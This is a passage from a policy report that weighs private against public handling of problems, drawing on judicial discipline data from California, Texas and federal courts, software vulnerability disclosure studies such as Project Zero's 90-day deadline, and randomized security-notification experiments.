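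In the five fiscal years from 2013–14 to 2017–18, the commission issued private discipline in 172 cases and public discipline in 26, according to the California State Auditor's *Commission on Judicial Performance* (2019). Of the 26 publicly disciplined judges, 15 had received private discipline before. The commission generally kept public discipline for very serious first offences and for judges who had already had a private sanction, so its own policy put many of the 15 in the public group. Their 58 percent share is therefore not a failure rate for private discipline.

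Counting forward from private sanctions gives a much lower figure. California issued about 31 private sanctions a year between 1995 and 2022, or some 310 in a decade. The 15 judges behind the 58 percent figure equal about 5 percent of that total. This is not a true repeat rate either, because some judges received several of those sanctions, and others offended again without anyone reporting it or received only another private sanction.

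Comparing how privately and publicly disciplined judges behave afterwards would not be enough to show which kind of discipline works better. The private cases are milder, and judges who made small mistakes may be easier to reform, which would make private discipline look more effective than it is. Removal makes public discipline look more effective, because the worst judges leave the public group and cannot offend again. Publicity may also lead to more complaints, since a lawyer who has read about a reprimand is more likely to recognise the next incident as part of a pattern.

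A fairer test would compare judges whose conduct was similar, such as those in cases where the commissioners disagreed over whether the admonishment should be private or public. Only the commission has the records needed to do this.

### What auditors found in the files

Individual files show more than totals about how private discipline goes wrong, but the California State Auditor waited years to see them. Legislators authorised an audit of the state's Commission on Judicial Performance in 2016, and the commission sued, arguing that its records were confidential. The audit went ahead only after a settlement in September 2018, according to *Investigation of California Commission on Judicial Performance Both Hits and Misses*, from IAALS, a legal reform institute at the University of Denver. The audit was the first outside review of the commission's operations in nearly 60 years.

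The California State Auditor examined 30 investigations and concluded that staff had skipped reasonable steps, such as interviewing relevant witnesses, in 11 of them. Six ended without discipline and the other five in private discipline.

One judge had already received private discipline three times for inappropriate remarks when the commission got another complaint about improper remarks, the eighth in 12 years to allege poor demeanour. The investigator found no transcript of the hearing and no witness who could confirm the account, and did not investigate further. The commission had previously disciplined the same judge after sending someone to watch the courtroom, but this time it sent nobody, and the case ended without discipline.

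Another judge admitted to misconduct on the bench and promised not to repeat it, so the commission closed the case. More complaints followed, and a complainant eventually sent transcripts that proved similar behaviour. The judge resigned under a confidential settlement that barred a return to judicial office. The auditors found similar complaints over five years.

The auditors also described a judge who let court staff perform judicial duties. Of their cases, this one is the closest to a judge signing AI drafts without reading them. The investigators visited the court more than once but never interviewed the staff involved. The judge gave two contradictory explanations and received an advisory letter.

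In the first two cases the commission already had the information it needed to see a pattern. When complaints are confidential, complainants cannot find one another, so only the overseer can connect their accounts. California's commission often didn't try to, and its intake lawyers had to check a judge's earlier complaints only if they were already recommending an investigation. The commission's director answered that investigators have limited time and may have had good reasons to stop, but the commission agreed to adopt the auditor's recommendations, including reviewing earlier complaints in every investigation.

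A judge's complaint history matters especially to the lawyer complaining about invented citations, because she would need evidence of a habit. The director of Washington State's commission told the auditors that it checks this history for repeated legal errors that infringe basic rights. With such a check, her complaint could help establish a pattern even if the commission dismissed it.

The 30 files are too few to establish a reliable error rate, and they contain no comparison with cases that were public from the start. But they show that private notice to an overseer can fail repeatedly with the same judge without anyone outside noticing.

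Some judges still leave office quietly before their disciplinary cases are resolved. In California, five retired or resigned in 2024 while proceedings were pending, according to the Daily Journal's *After years of criticism, California's judicial discipline agency shows signs*. The state's judicial discipline commission has since made leaving less attractive by pursuing more cases in 2025 against judges who had retired or were leaving, as the Daily Journal's *Judicial watchdog signals tougher stance as retirements no longer shield judges* (2026) reported.

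### Reuters' national count

In a 2020 report on judicial misconduct across the states, Reuters counted 1,509 public cases over roughly 12 years and another 3,613 in which a state disciplined a judge but withheld the judge's identity. About seven in ten cases were private, a somewhat lower share than in California. Nine in ten of the judges who received public sanctions returned to the bench.

The IAALS's *Reuters Report on State Judicial Discipline* praised the Reuters investigation for exposing appalling cases but rejected its claim to be a comprehensive accounting. Much misconduct never leads to a complaint. Reuters also did not report the total number of complaints the states had received, though California, New York and Texas alone receive more than 5,000 a year. And it did not estimate what proportion of its cases the commissions had handled wrongly.

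The last objection is the most serious. A private sanction may be right for a minor conflict of interest, but readers cannot tell from a count which private sanctions were appropriate and which hid an abuse. The total number of complaints matters less, because most complaints fail for reasons unrelated to secrecy. The relevant total for judging private discipline is the number of cases in which a commission found something to correct, and Reuters counted those.

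IAALS also thought the examples gave a lurid picture. Reuters acknowledged that most misconduct deserves a punishment short of removal, yet it illustrated the nine in ten sanctioned judges who returned to the bench with cases such as a judge who had sex in chambers. The same figure can also support public discipline, because if most sanctioned judges will hear cases again, it is useful for the people who appear before them to know their names.

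Private discipline has continued since Reuters' count. Michigan privately disciplined 14 judges in 2025. In Oklahoma the same year, the council that investigated a judge wanted a private reprimand, but the court made it public. The North Carolina court described earlier did the reverse in 2023. When a court has the final say, it can therefore override an overseer's preference for secrecy or publicity.

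### Error rates in the federal system

In 2006, a committee led by Justice Stephen Breyer reported how often the federal courts had mishandled complaints against judges under the 1980 Act. In the great majority of the cases it examined, the error rate was 2 to 3 percent, which the committee took as a sign that the system had no serious flaw. In a small number of high-visibility cases, the rate was nearly 30 percent, which the committee called "far too high", according to an IAALS commentator who had worked on the report.

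An error rate of 2 or 3 percent across all complaints doesn't show whether chief judges handle the valid ones well or very poorly. If Donahue's estimate of how many complaints are frivolous or fall outside the rules is right, a chief judge could dismiss every complaint unread and still be wrong only 1 to 5 percent of the time.

High-visibility cases are probably a better test, because a complaint that attracts attention is more likely to have some substance. They are also likely to be harder, and there are too few of them to give a precise rate. The tenfold difference therefore does not show that publicity caused the mistakes, though it suggests that publicity does not always prevent them. A finder who goes to the press can make an overseer pay attention, but the overseer may still get the case wrong.

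For the same reason, nobody should apply the 30 percent figure to the thousands of private complaints. Some may have contained equally serious allegations that never reached a newspaper, but the committee's two rates are not enough to determine how many.

### What Texas changed in January 2026

Texas has recently limited private discipline, though published accounts differ on how far. The Texas Tribune reported in the week before a November 2025 referendum that Senate Bill 293 had removed the State Commission on Judicial Conduct's power to issue private sanctions. The commission's undated page, *Private Sanctions*, still describes them and mentions no new limit.

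Much of the confusion over whether Texas ended private sanctions comes from drafts of the bill. An earlier version, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 293* (2025), would have ended them from January 1, 2026, as would a version from the lower house. The enrolled act, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 293*, dropped that change and still lists "a private sanction" among the actions the commission may take.

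The actual limit is in a constitutional amendment, the Texas Legislature's *S.J.R. No. 27* (2025), which voters approved in November 2025. It has applied since January 1, 2026.

| Situation | Sanction the Texas commission may issue |
|---|---|
| The judge has had no private order under the new clause, and the complaint alleges no crime | Private or public |
| The judge has already had a private order under the new clause | Public only |
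| The complaint alleges conduct that would be a crime | Public only |
| The commission finds misconduct after a formal hearing | Public only, or a recommendation that the judge be removed or retired |

The same limits apply to orders to take additional training. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) wrongly describes the general power to sanction judges as a power to act privately; the word in the enrolled amendment is "public".

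Only orders under the new clause count towards the restriction on a second private sanction, so a judge's private sanctions from before 2026 apparently do not. The exception for crimes depends on what the complaint alleges, so a complainant who accuses a judge of a crime rules out a private sanction, although the commission can still dismiss the complaint. Anyone who knowingly files a false complaint risks a penalty of up to $500 the first time and up to $10,000 after repeated offences.

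The Texas rule works a little like a disclosure deadline in software. The judge gets one chance to correct the problem in private, but a second finding of misconduct, rather than a date, triggers publicity.

Researchers could use the change to test whether the threat of publicity deters repetition, by comparing how many judges offended again after a first private sanction in the years before 2026 with how many did so after a first private sanction received later. But Texas changed much else at about the same time. From September 2025, Senate Bill 293 widened the definition of misconduct to include failure to meet court deadlines and persistent violations of bail law. It also gave the commission new timetables and introduced the fines for false complaints. The amendment replaced the commission's membership, giving seven of the 13 seats to citizens appointed by the governor. An increase in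 sanctions after 2026 could therefore result from more misconduct, the broader definition or a stricter commission.

Comparing judges sanctioned in late 2025 with judges sanctioned in early 2026 would avoid much of this. Both groups would be subject to the same definitions and face the same new commission if they offended again. On the literal wording, only the 2025 group could still receive another private sanction. If that group reoffended more often, the threat of publicity facing the 2026 group would be a plausible reason for the difference.

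The numbers would be small, however. In 2024 the commission received about 1,100 complaints, and only 49 led to any discipline. Suppose 30 judges a year receive a first private sanction, and a study follows those sanctioned in the three years before the change and the three years after. If 20 percent of the earlier group and 15 percent of the later group offended again, that would be 18 judges against 13 or 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A comparison limited to a few months before and after the change would detect only a very large effect.

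If a second finding must be public, some commissioners may dismiss a doubtful case that they would once have settled with a private warning. Recorded repeat offences would then fall even if judges' conduct had not changed. A careful study would therefore count credible complaints as well as sanctions, but it could not show whether publicity works better for a first minor offence, because Texas still allows private sanctions for those.

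### Summaries without names

Some commissions publish what a judge did without naming the judge. The Commission on Judicial Performance's *Private Discipline Summaries* (2016) go back to 1985 and group advisory letters by type of misconduct. Arizona also publishes summaries without names, and Texas posts its private sanctions by year.

In the summaries in *Private Discipline*, California's Commission on Judicial Performance omits or obscures details that might identify the judge. The commission acknowledges that this makes the summaries less informative, but it considers a shortened account better than none. It says the summaries are meant to educate judges and the public and to help judges avoid improper conduct.

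CalCoastNews described a California case without naming the judge. On the day set for a criminal trial, the judge removed the defendant's lawyer, jailed the defendant for disobeying an order to be quiet, and then raised the bail significantly before a new lawyer appeared. Other judges can learn from this account what the commission will not tolerate, and defence lawyers can learn what is worth reporting. But the next defendant in that courtroom cannot tell that the account is about the judge hearing the case. Similarly, a summary of the chatbot's advice on blood thinners that didn't name the chatbot could lead other companies to test their products, but patients who use that chatbot would keep trusting it.

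The person who complained learns little more, since California, like Alaska, does not tell them what corrective action it took. The governor of any state, the President of the United States and California's Commission on Judicial Appointments can obtain the full text of a private sanction when they are considering a judge for office. Voters, who also choose judges in California, have no right to see it.

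Summaries without names are most useful for helping other judges learn from one judge's mistake. They do much less to stop that judge from repeating it, because readers cannot tell whether two summaries concern the same person. A commission could solve this by giving each judge a permanent code, which would show repeated sanctions while keeping the name secret.

The code would carry some risk of identifying the judge, since each new summary would add clues. The risk would be greatest in small counties, where naming the court may be enough to identify the judge. Discipline was also most frequent in those counties. In the 1990s, California counties with one or two judicial positions had a yearly average of 56.7 disciplined judges per 1,000 positions, compared with 29.1 in the largest counties, although the small-county figure is based on only 17 cases.

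## What patching and attack data show about software flaws

A disclosure deadline protects people only if the prospect of publication makes vendors patch faster, and if faster patching prevents more attacks than publication attracts. Researchers have measured both effects in real software, but none could randomly choose which flaws became public early, which limits how well each study can establish cause and effect.

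### How publication affects the speed of a fix

Ashish Arora and Rahul Telang, two of the economists who developed the deadline model described earlier, measured the first effect in 2010 with Ramayya Krishnan and Yubao Yang. They used records from the CERT Coordination Center and the security website SecurityFocus to determine when each flaw became public and when the vendor released a patch to fix it. Once a flaw was public, the chance that the vendor would release a patch on any given day rose about two and a half times.

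The worked example with invented numbers used the same ratio. Multiplying a daily chance of 1 in 60 by 2.5 gives 1 in 24, which cuts the average wait from 60 days to 24.

The true effect of publication could be smaller or larger than estimated. Some finders publish early because a flaw looks urgent, for instance when criminals are already using it. Vendors would hurry to fix such flaws anyway, so these cases make publication look more effective than it is. Other finders publish because the vendor has ignored them for months. These vendors are habitually slow, so their cases make publication look less effective than it is. A researcher can adjust for the severity of a flaw or the type of vendor, but not for what a finder concluded about the vendor after months of unanswered emails.

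### Attacks before and after publication

A zero-day attack exploits a flaw that is not yet public. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) searched for such attacks in data from 11 million Windows computers, whose owners used Symantec's security software and had agreed to share the data. They started from flaws that were already public, identified malicious files that exploited each one, and looked up when those files first appeared in Symantec's download records. If a file appeared before the flaw became public, they counted it as a zero-day attack.

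The study found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before the flaws became public, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted an average of 312 days before publication, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. The real durations may be longer, because the download records began only in February 2008. Because these periods are measured to the date of publication rather than the date the vendor learned of the flaw, some attacks may have continued while a finder and a vendor were keeping the flaw secret in good faith.

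After these flaws were published, Symantec recorded between 183 and 85,000 more malicious files a day exploiting them, and Bilge and Dumitras reported that attacks increased by up to 100,000 times. Before publication, most attackers were selective, and 15 of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers.

Secret attacks hit far fewer machines than public ones, which supports Rescorla's view that secret attacks do less damage. But machine counts are a poor measure of damage when attackers choose their targets. The Stuxnet worm, which exploited one of the 18 flaws, targeted industrial control systems, where one infected computer may cause more damage than a thousand infected home PCs.

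The 18 flaws behind the growth of up to 100,000 times were unusual because attackers already had a working attack for each one. Bilge and Dumitras think that other criminals then copied those attacks. A flaw without a ready-made attack would probably be attacked less. The method may also undercount early attacks, since it would miss any malicious file that disappeared before Symantec's software could recognise it.

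The more important limit for a finder is that the study compares each flaw with itself, before and after publication. All 18 flaws eventually became public, and vendors may have had fixes ready for some of them. The increase therefore shows the effect of publication on attacks, but not whether full disclosure leads to more attacks than coordinated disclosure.

### Full disclosure compared with limited disclosure

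In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Mitra and Ransbotham compared attacks on flaws that finders published at once with attacks on flaws that finders first reported to the software vendor or to security companies. Their data came from intrusion detection systems, which raise an alert when network traffic looks like an attack. They wrote in an LSE Business Review article that they used 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to Bhattacharya's summary of the paper.

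Under full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more firms. On any given day, a firm that had not yet been attacked was also more likely to suffer its first attack. But the total number of attacks was about the same, because they both started and ended sooner. Mitra and Ransbotham think attackers gave up sooner because firms had adopted countermeasures sooner, and they do not conclude that limited disclosure is better. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), an earlier analysis, found slightly fewer total attacks under full disclosure.

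The same number of alerts can reflect different amounts of harm, because an alert records an attempt, which may fail. Attempts in the first week after publication, when few firms have a fix, are more likely to succeed than attempts six months later. Full disclosure shifts attempts towards that first week, so the same number could lead to more break-ins. But firms that know about the flaw may block more attempts. Alerts alone cannot show which effect is larger.

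The sample probably makes full disclosure look better than it would be for most users. All 960 firms were clients of a company that monitored their networks, so they were well placed to act on a public warning. A small clinic with no security staff would face the same attackers but be less able to act on the warning. Mitra and Ransbotham warn that poorer and less sophisticated groups may suffer more of the harm from disclosure.

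The two groups of flaws may also have differed from the start. Finders who publish at once may favour flaws that are easy to demonstrate, and attacks on those flaws would spread quickly under any disclosure policy. Mitra and Ransbotham used details from a national vulnerability database to account for such differences, but the database does not record why a finder chose to publish.

In the 2007 results, full disclosure had a greater effect in periods when finders reported many other flaws, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overworked security staff. With so many more disclosures in 2026, immediate publication may now do more damage than the old data suggest.

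Some companies buy information about flaws from the people who find them and use it to build filters that protect their own customers before publication. Bilge and Dumitras reported that two of these programmes paid up to $10,000. In *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey examined two years of security alerts and found that this kind of disclosure reduced the spread, risk and number of attacks. The buyers choose which flaws to pay for, so this comparison has the same weakness as the others. Still, the result suggests that private notice works better when it also reaches someone who can protect users before a fix exists.

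### Project Zero's 90-day deadline

Google's Project Zero has applied a fixed deadline to more than 2,000 flaws and publishes the results. For over a decade before it adopted the deadline, its researchers had let vendors set the timetable. Many fixes took more than six months, and some flaws were never fixed, according to its policy page (Google Project Zero, 2019; last updated July 2025).

Project Zero sends the vendor a detailed report and gives it 90 days to release a fix. If the vendor commits to releasing one shortly afterwards, the team can wait up to 14 more days. Otherwise it publishes the technical details before a fix is available. If the vendor refuses to repair the flaw, the team publishes the report with an assessment of the vendor's answer. The deadline is only seven days for a flaw that criminals are already exploiting. Willis (2021) announced a rule that the team withholds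 the details for 30 days after a timely fix so that users can install it.

By July 29, 2025, Project Zero had set its 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws, and vendors had fixed 95.5 percent of them in time. That figure includes fixes made during the 14-day extension, which the team introduced in February 2015. Before the extension, vendors missed the deadline for 35 of 204 flaws (17 percent). Afterwards, they fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws (85 percent) within 90 days and another 238 during the extension, while 60 became public without a fix. The share of flaws not fixed within 90 days fell only from 17 to 15 percent, so most of the apparent improvement came from the extra two weeks.

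Vendors did fix flaws faster for a time. Schoen (2022), a member of the team, reported that fixes took an average of 61 days from 2019 to 2021. The yearly average fell from 67 days to 52 over that period, according to Techzine's *Software vendors fix security bugs in 52 days on average* (2022).

The deadline probably explains some of the drop in waits from six months or more to 61 days. But Project Zero has no comparison group of flaws reported without a deadline over the same years, and vendors had other reasons to improve. According to PortSwigger, Schoen also cautioned that vendors may act faster on the team's reports because they trust them and know that publication will follow.

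Some of the speed may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that others reported. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have put its reports ahead of those with no specific timeline. If a vendor fixes one flaw sooner only by making another wait, users gain less than the averages suggest.

Vendors usually fix a flaw when they face a credible deadline. In the worked example, a deadline became worthwhile once vendors met it 54 percent of the time, and they have met Project Zero's deadline far more often than that. The team has extended deadlines in only 10 of 2,103 cases. One was for Spectre and Meltdown, a set of flaws in computer processors, which took 216 days. A finder without Google's reputation might have less success, because the vendor could doubt both the report and the threat to publish.

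Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw hardly helps attackers, because its reports usually describe one of several flaws a real attack would need, and anyone skilled enough to supply the rest could usually find another way in. The argument is plausible for flaws that take great skill to exploit, although the team gives no attack counts to support it. It does not apply to the poison prompt, which anyone could paste into the chatbot.

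### Announcing a flaw before a fix exists

A vendor's fix may have to pass through another company before it reaches users. If a chipmaker repairs its driver, for example, the phone maker must include the repair in its own update, and the phone's owner must install that update. Willis (2025) used the term "upstream patch gap" for the time between the vendor's fix and the second company's use of it. Project Zero had been studying chips and drivers, where this gap can leave users exposed long after the vendor has met its deadline.

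Project Zero began a trial on July 29, 2025, to shorten the gap. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it now announces who received the report, which product is affected, and when the deadline expires, but gives no technical details. A phone maker that sees an announcement about a driver it uses can ask the chipmaker about the flaw and prepare an update. Willis acknowledged that the announcements might bring unwelcome attention to vendors whose products no other company builds on, but those vendors now account for a minority of the team's reports.

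Each announcement is a public report that accompanies private notice. The judicial equivalent would be a public list of judges under complaint, and the concern in *Landmark* about unfounded charges would be a strong reason not to publish it. Software vendors have less to fear from a list of reported flaws. As Willis argued, people expect any complex program to have flaws, so news that someone has found one does not imply wrongdoing.

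So far the announcements have not clearly made vendors fix flaws faster. As of November 3, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 107 flaws that the team had reported in 2026, only 46 of which had been with the vendor for a full 90 days. The team's *Reporting Transparency 2025* covers the first months of the trial. The table below counts an apparent duplicate in the 2025 list once and omits one report with no fix time.

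| When Project Zero reported the flaws | Number of flaws | Fixed within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 to July 2025 | 1,927 | 85% |
| June to December 2025 | 38 | 66% |
| January to early August 2026 | 46 | 80% |

The two later groups are small, so a few slow products have a large effect. Three flaws in BigWave, a Google component, took about 200 days each to fix. In November 2026, five of the six unfixed flaws past their deadline were also in Google products, either Pixel phones or the Android operating system.

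The trial has produced little data on the gap it was meant to close. Project Zero wants to record when each fix first reaches a user's device, but it knows that date for only 11 of the 57 flaws in its 2026 table of completed reports. In one entry from 2025, Samsung had a fix for a flaw in its image software on October 7, and the first phone known to receive it got it three weeks later, on October 28.

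### Whether 90 days still makes sense with AI

With AI tools, researchers can send a vendor many more reports at once, but a fixed deadline still gives the vendor 90 days for each. Between August 25 and October 30, 2026, Project Zero sent Apple 43 reports, almost as many as the 51 it had sent to all vendors in the year up to then. By November 3, Apple had fixed ten of the 43 flaws. The public table does not show how the team found them. Google also has a project, Big Sleep, that uses AI to look for flaws and is trying out the same announcement policy.

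If attackers can quickly turn a fix into an attack, there is less reason to withhold technical details for 30 days after the fix comes out. Project Zero had already observed that attackers study fixes to learn about flaws, and in 2026 The Decoder reported that AI could produce a working attack from a fix in 30 minutes. Lbath and colleagues found that the time from disclosure to attack had not changed, which is compatible with that report because attackers may not exploit every flaw they could.

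Attackers were also quick before they had such tools. Bilge and Dumitras examined when attackers began to exploit flaws that became public between 2008 and 2011. For 42 percent of these flaws, an attack appeared within 30 days of disclosure.

Independent rediscovery is the better reason to shorten the deadline. The yearly rate RAND found in 2017, before AI tools were common, implies only a 1.4 percent chance that somebody else finds a given flaw within 90 days. Bagnall's estimate for Samba in 2026 was about a third, though over no fixed period. The two figures also come from very different software, so AI may not explain the whole difference. But a vendor can no longer assume that a flaw will stay secret for three months.

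The Dirty Frag case suggests that the deadline should be much shorter, since even five days of secrecy proved too long, but the record of fix times suggests caution about shortening it. Of the 46 flaws from 2026 that had been with vendors for at least 90 days, the following numbers would have been fixed by each deadline if vendors had worked at the same pace.

| Deadline | Fixed by then | Published without a fix |
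|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 5 | 41 |
| 30 days | 15 | 31 |
| 45 days | 20 | 26 |
| 90 days | 37 | 9 |

Cutting the deadline from 90 days to 45 would nearly triple the number of flaws published without a fix. At day 45, 26 flaws were still unfixed. If other people found a third of them by day 90, that would be about nine flaws, and some of those people would be honest. Publishing at day 45 would reveal all 26 to everyone, so on these numbers the longer deadline protects users better.

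The argument for a shorter deadline therefore depends on whether vendors would speed up. Some probably could, because the date of a fix often depends on the vendor's release schedule as well as on how hard the flaw is to repair. Oracle fixed five flaws in its VirtualBox software on the same day in September 2026, and Samsung released five fixes together in October. Project Zero says that one vendor began releasing security updates twice as often in response to the 90-day policy, so a shorter deadline might lead others to do the same.

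No single deadline would suit every product. FreeType's developers, whose software displays fonts, fixed each of four flaws within four days. Imagination, which makes graphics technology, took 84 to 101 days to fix each of its four. A 90-day deadline is therefore generous for FreeType but tight for Imagination. This fits the models in which the best deadline depends on how hard the fix is to write.

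If rediscovery became so common that finders had to assume criminals already knew about every flaw, Project Zero's seven-day rule would be the natural standard. Vendors fixed only five of the 46 flaws within seven days. Google extended the deadline for four flaws to between 23 and 101 days, even though they were under active attack. When criminals already know about a flaw and a fix is weeks away, telling users how to protect themselves, for example by switching off the affected feature, may do more good than keeping the flaw secret.

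## Experiments that notified people of security flaws

Researchers who compare published flaws with secret ones cannot tell why each finder chose to publish. Experiments on private notice avoid this problem. Researchers scan the internet for systems with a particular flaw, choose at random which owners to warn, and keep scanning to see who repairs it. Because the choice is random, careful owners should be about equally common in the warned and unwarned groups. If the warned group repairs many more systems, the warning almost certainly caused the difference.

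Some experiments leave a control group without notice until the end. Others warn everyone in stages, in random order, so the owners still waiting serve as the control group. The staged design leaves fewer people exposed to a flaw the researchers know about, but it cannot show how many owners would eventually have acted without a warning.

### Private notice after worldwide publicity

In 2014, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues used the staged design to study Heartbleed, the flaw in encryption software mentioned earlier. Despite worldwide news coverage, patching levelled off after two weeks, according to the abstract of their talk at CCC, a hackers' congress. Three weeks after the flaw became public, they looked up a contact address for each network that still had vulnerable machines and randomly divided the 4,648 addresses into two groups. They emailed the first group on April 28 and the second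 on May 7. They counted an owner as patching once at least one of its machines was safe.

| Time since the first emails | Notified owners who had begun patching | Owners not yet notified who had begun patching |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| 8 days | 39.5% | 26.8% |

Within eight days, the email had led about one in eight owners to start patching sooner than they otherwise would have. The second group caught up after its own email, and about 57 percent of both groups had started within a couple of weeks. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025), a review of such campaigns, lists this result as 57 percent mitigated, but some of those owners may have patched only one of their many machines.

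The flaw had been publicly reported before these owners got a private notice, and the notice still led to more repairs. All 17 operators who answered a survey already knew about Heartbleed from news coverage, but the email listed the addresses of the machines that still had the flaw. The operators most often explained that somebody else controlled those machines or that their own scans must have missed them. Similarly, a court that read a newspaper article about judges who sign unchecked AI drafts would still not know which of its own orders contain invented precedents.

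### How much difference a notice makes

*You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) tested notices about three problems less famous than Heartbleed: industrial control systems that anyone could reach over the internet, firewalls with gaps in them, and servers that criminals could use to flood other people's machines with traffic. The best notice, a detailed email sent straight to the network's contact address, led an additional 11 percent of contacts to fix something. No notice had a detectable effect on the servers that could be used for flooding, whose owners had often received warnings before. The firewall result is a little less reliable because the researchers had to warn every owner before a related study came out, which left only the weeks before the emails as a comparison.

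*Hey, You Have a Problem* (Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2016) studied 44,790 vulnerable websites. Nearly all ran old versions of WordPress, a popular program for building websites, with publicly known flaws. The other 925 had flaws that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody else had found. One fifth of the sites received no notice during the experiment.

The largest effect comes from an experiment on a legal problem. In *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020) studied 4,594 owners of German websites that let Google store visitors' full IP addresses, a practice that a German court had found to violate data protection law.

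| Experiment | Fixed without notice | Fixed with notice | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock and colleagues, WordPress flaws | 23.3% | 25.8% | About a month |
| Stock and colleagues, previously unknown flaws | 2.2% | 12.6% | About a month |
| Maass and colleagues, data protection problem | 9.2% | 56.6% | Two months |

Many WordPress owners update their sites anyway, so a notice added little. The unknown flaws almost never disappeared without a notice, and even with one, seven in eight sites still had the flaw a month later. A new flaw that an outsider discovers in an AI system is more like these unknown flaws, since the company may have no other way to learn of it.

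*Make notifications great again* describes several large campaigns and lists many ways a notice can fail. These failures are of three kinds: the notice does not arrive, the recipient does not believe it, or the recipient does not act on it.

### Notices that do not arrive

Stock and colleagues sent 35,832 reports and counted only 2,064 (5.8 percent) as received, meaning that somebody opened the report by following a link or replying to the email. When the researchers wrote to standard addresses, such as "webmaster" at the site's own domain, every email bounced for half of the WordPress sites. But an owner who read the email and distrusted the link would also count as not reached, so the 5.8 percent figure doesn't separate failed delivery from distrust.

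The researchers also tried intermediaries, which should be easier to reach. Five hosting companies were responsible for 2,082 of the vulnerable sites, and none of them opened a report. Half of the 20 national response teams, which coordinate security warnings within their countries, replied but opened none of the reports. The choice of route made little difference to WordPress repairs. Emails to the domain's registered contact increased repairs by 13.8 percent over the control group, and emails to standard addresses increased them by 7.7 percent, according to the corrected figures in the *Errata Slip* (2016).

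Li and colleagues found a larger gap between direct notice and notice through a coordinator. They sent some reports to national response teams and asked the American team, US-CERT, to distribute others. The table shows the share of contacts who had fixed at least one machine after two days.

| Route | Firewalls | Industrial control systems |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed email to the network's contact | 9.8% | 6.8% |
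| National response team | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| US-CERT | 1.4% | 1.0% |

A team that checks reports before forwarding them may need more than two days, but direct notice still did significantly better over the full two weeks. Reports sent through US-CERT had no more effect than sending no report. Li and colleagues suspected that US-CERT had not passed the reports on, and one national team told them it had received none.

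Coordinators can do better. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) describes emails sent in 2018 to 168 national response teams about a flaw in nameservers, the machines that translate domain names into internet addresses. The emails linked to a web page where each team could follow its progress and compare itself with the others. Over three campaigns, owners fixed 97.96 percent of the vulnerable domains and 53.59 percent of the vulnerable nameservers. Both figures include repairs that owners would have made anyway. One nameserver can also serve thousands of domains, so a few large operators may account for much of the domain figure. Still, repairs sped up after the emails with the comparison page. A finder who uses a coordinator should at least ask it to confirm that it has forwarded the report.

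Collecting addresses carefully also helps notices reach their recipients. German law requires almost every website to publish contact details, and Maass and colleagues copied these by hand, which took about 75 seconds per site. Only 3.5 percent of their emails and 5.8 percent of their letters were returned as undeliverable, although spam filters may have silently discarded more emails. An AI developer's equivalent of a contact page would be a reporting form that outsiders can easily find.

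Campaigns that rely on automatic addresses still get poor results. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) describes 111,951 emails sent to standard addresses in 2023 about errors in the settings meant to stop criminals from forging a domain's email. Two weeks later, owners had corrected 3.3 percent of the errors. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* lists a 2024 campaign in which owners fixed 2.25 percent of 15,046 poorly protected servers for internet-connected devices.

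### Notices that recipients do not believe

An unexpected email about a security problem looks much like a common type of fraud. Li and colleagues sent some of their firewall notices in German and Dutch translation, and these led to fewer repairs than the English originals. Several recipients said they had suspected fraud because they did not expect an American university to write in their language. Each group had only 29 to 72 contacts, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

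In the German experiment, 68.7 percent of the owners who answered a survey agreed that the notice seemed trustworthy. The share among all notified owners is probably lower, because those who distrusted the notice were less likely to answer a survey from the same people. Some recipients wondered why a private citizen would pay postage to tell them about a faulty setting. The man with the chatbot might face the same suspicion if he wrote to the company.

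Trust did not predict action very well, however. Owners rated the citizen's messages as the least trustworthy but acted on them about as often as on messages from university computer scientists. Maass and colleagues suggest that some recipients may have feared the citizen was preparing to sue.

A finder can reduce the need for trust by making the report easy to check. The German notices mentioned a free online tool that tested any website for the problem, and nearly half of the notified owners used it. In the survey, about a third of those who explained why they trusted the notice said that they could verify it. It is less clear whether checking leads to more repairs, since offering such a tool had no significant effect in an earlier experiment. But making a report easy to check takes little effort. The lawyer can list the two citations, and the man can send the exact wording of his question.

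### Notices that recipients read and do not act on

Stock and colleagues estimated that an owner who had read the report had about a 40 percent chance of repairing the flaw. Li and colleagues found that at most 40 percent of the contacts who visited their information page fixed anything. In both experiments, most of the people who had clearly seen the warning left the flaw in place. These people had made the effort to open a link, so the repair rate among recipients in general would probably have been lower.

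Of 54 German owners who explained why the problem remained, 20 said they did not know how to solve it and 12 said it was not a priority. Detailed instructions might help the first group. In Li and colleagues' experiment, detailed emails led to about 55 percent more repairs than short ones after two days, but the gap narrowed later and was not statistically significant. Other recipients know how to act but have little reason to. *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a study of companies that host many customers' websites on shared machines, found that most believed their own infrastructure could withstand malicious activity on a customer's site. Many did not closely monitor abuse or make customers fix it.

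The German experiment shows that the reason a notice gives for acting can matter a lot. Maass and colleagues randomly varied whether the notice came by letter or email, who sent it, and whether it mentioned privacy, the law, or the law and possible fines.

| Feature of the notice | Owners who fixed the problem before any reminder |
|---|---|
| No notice | 7% |
| Email | 34% |
| Letter | 44% |
| From computer scientists | 39% |
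| From a private citizen | 40% |
| From a university law group | 45% |
| Mentions privacy only | 30% |
| Mentions the law | 43% |
| Mentions the law and fines | 50% |

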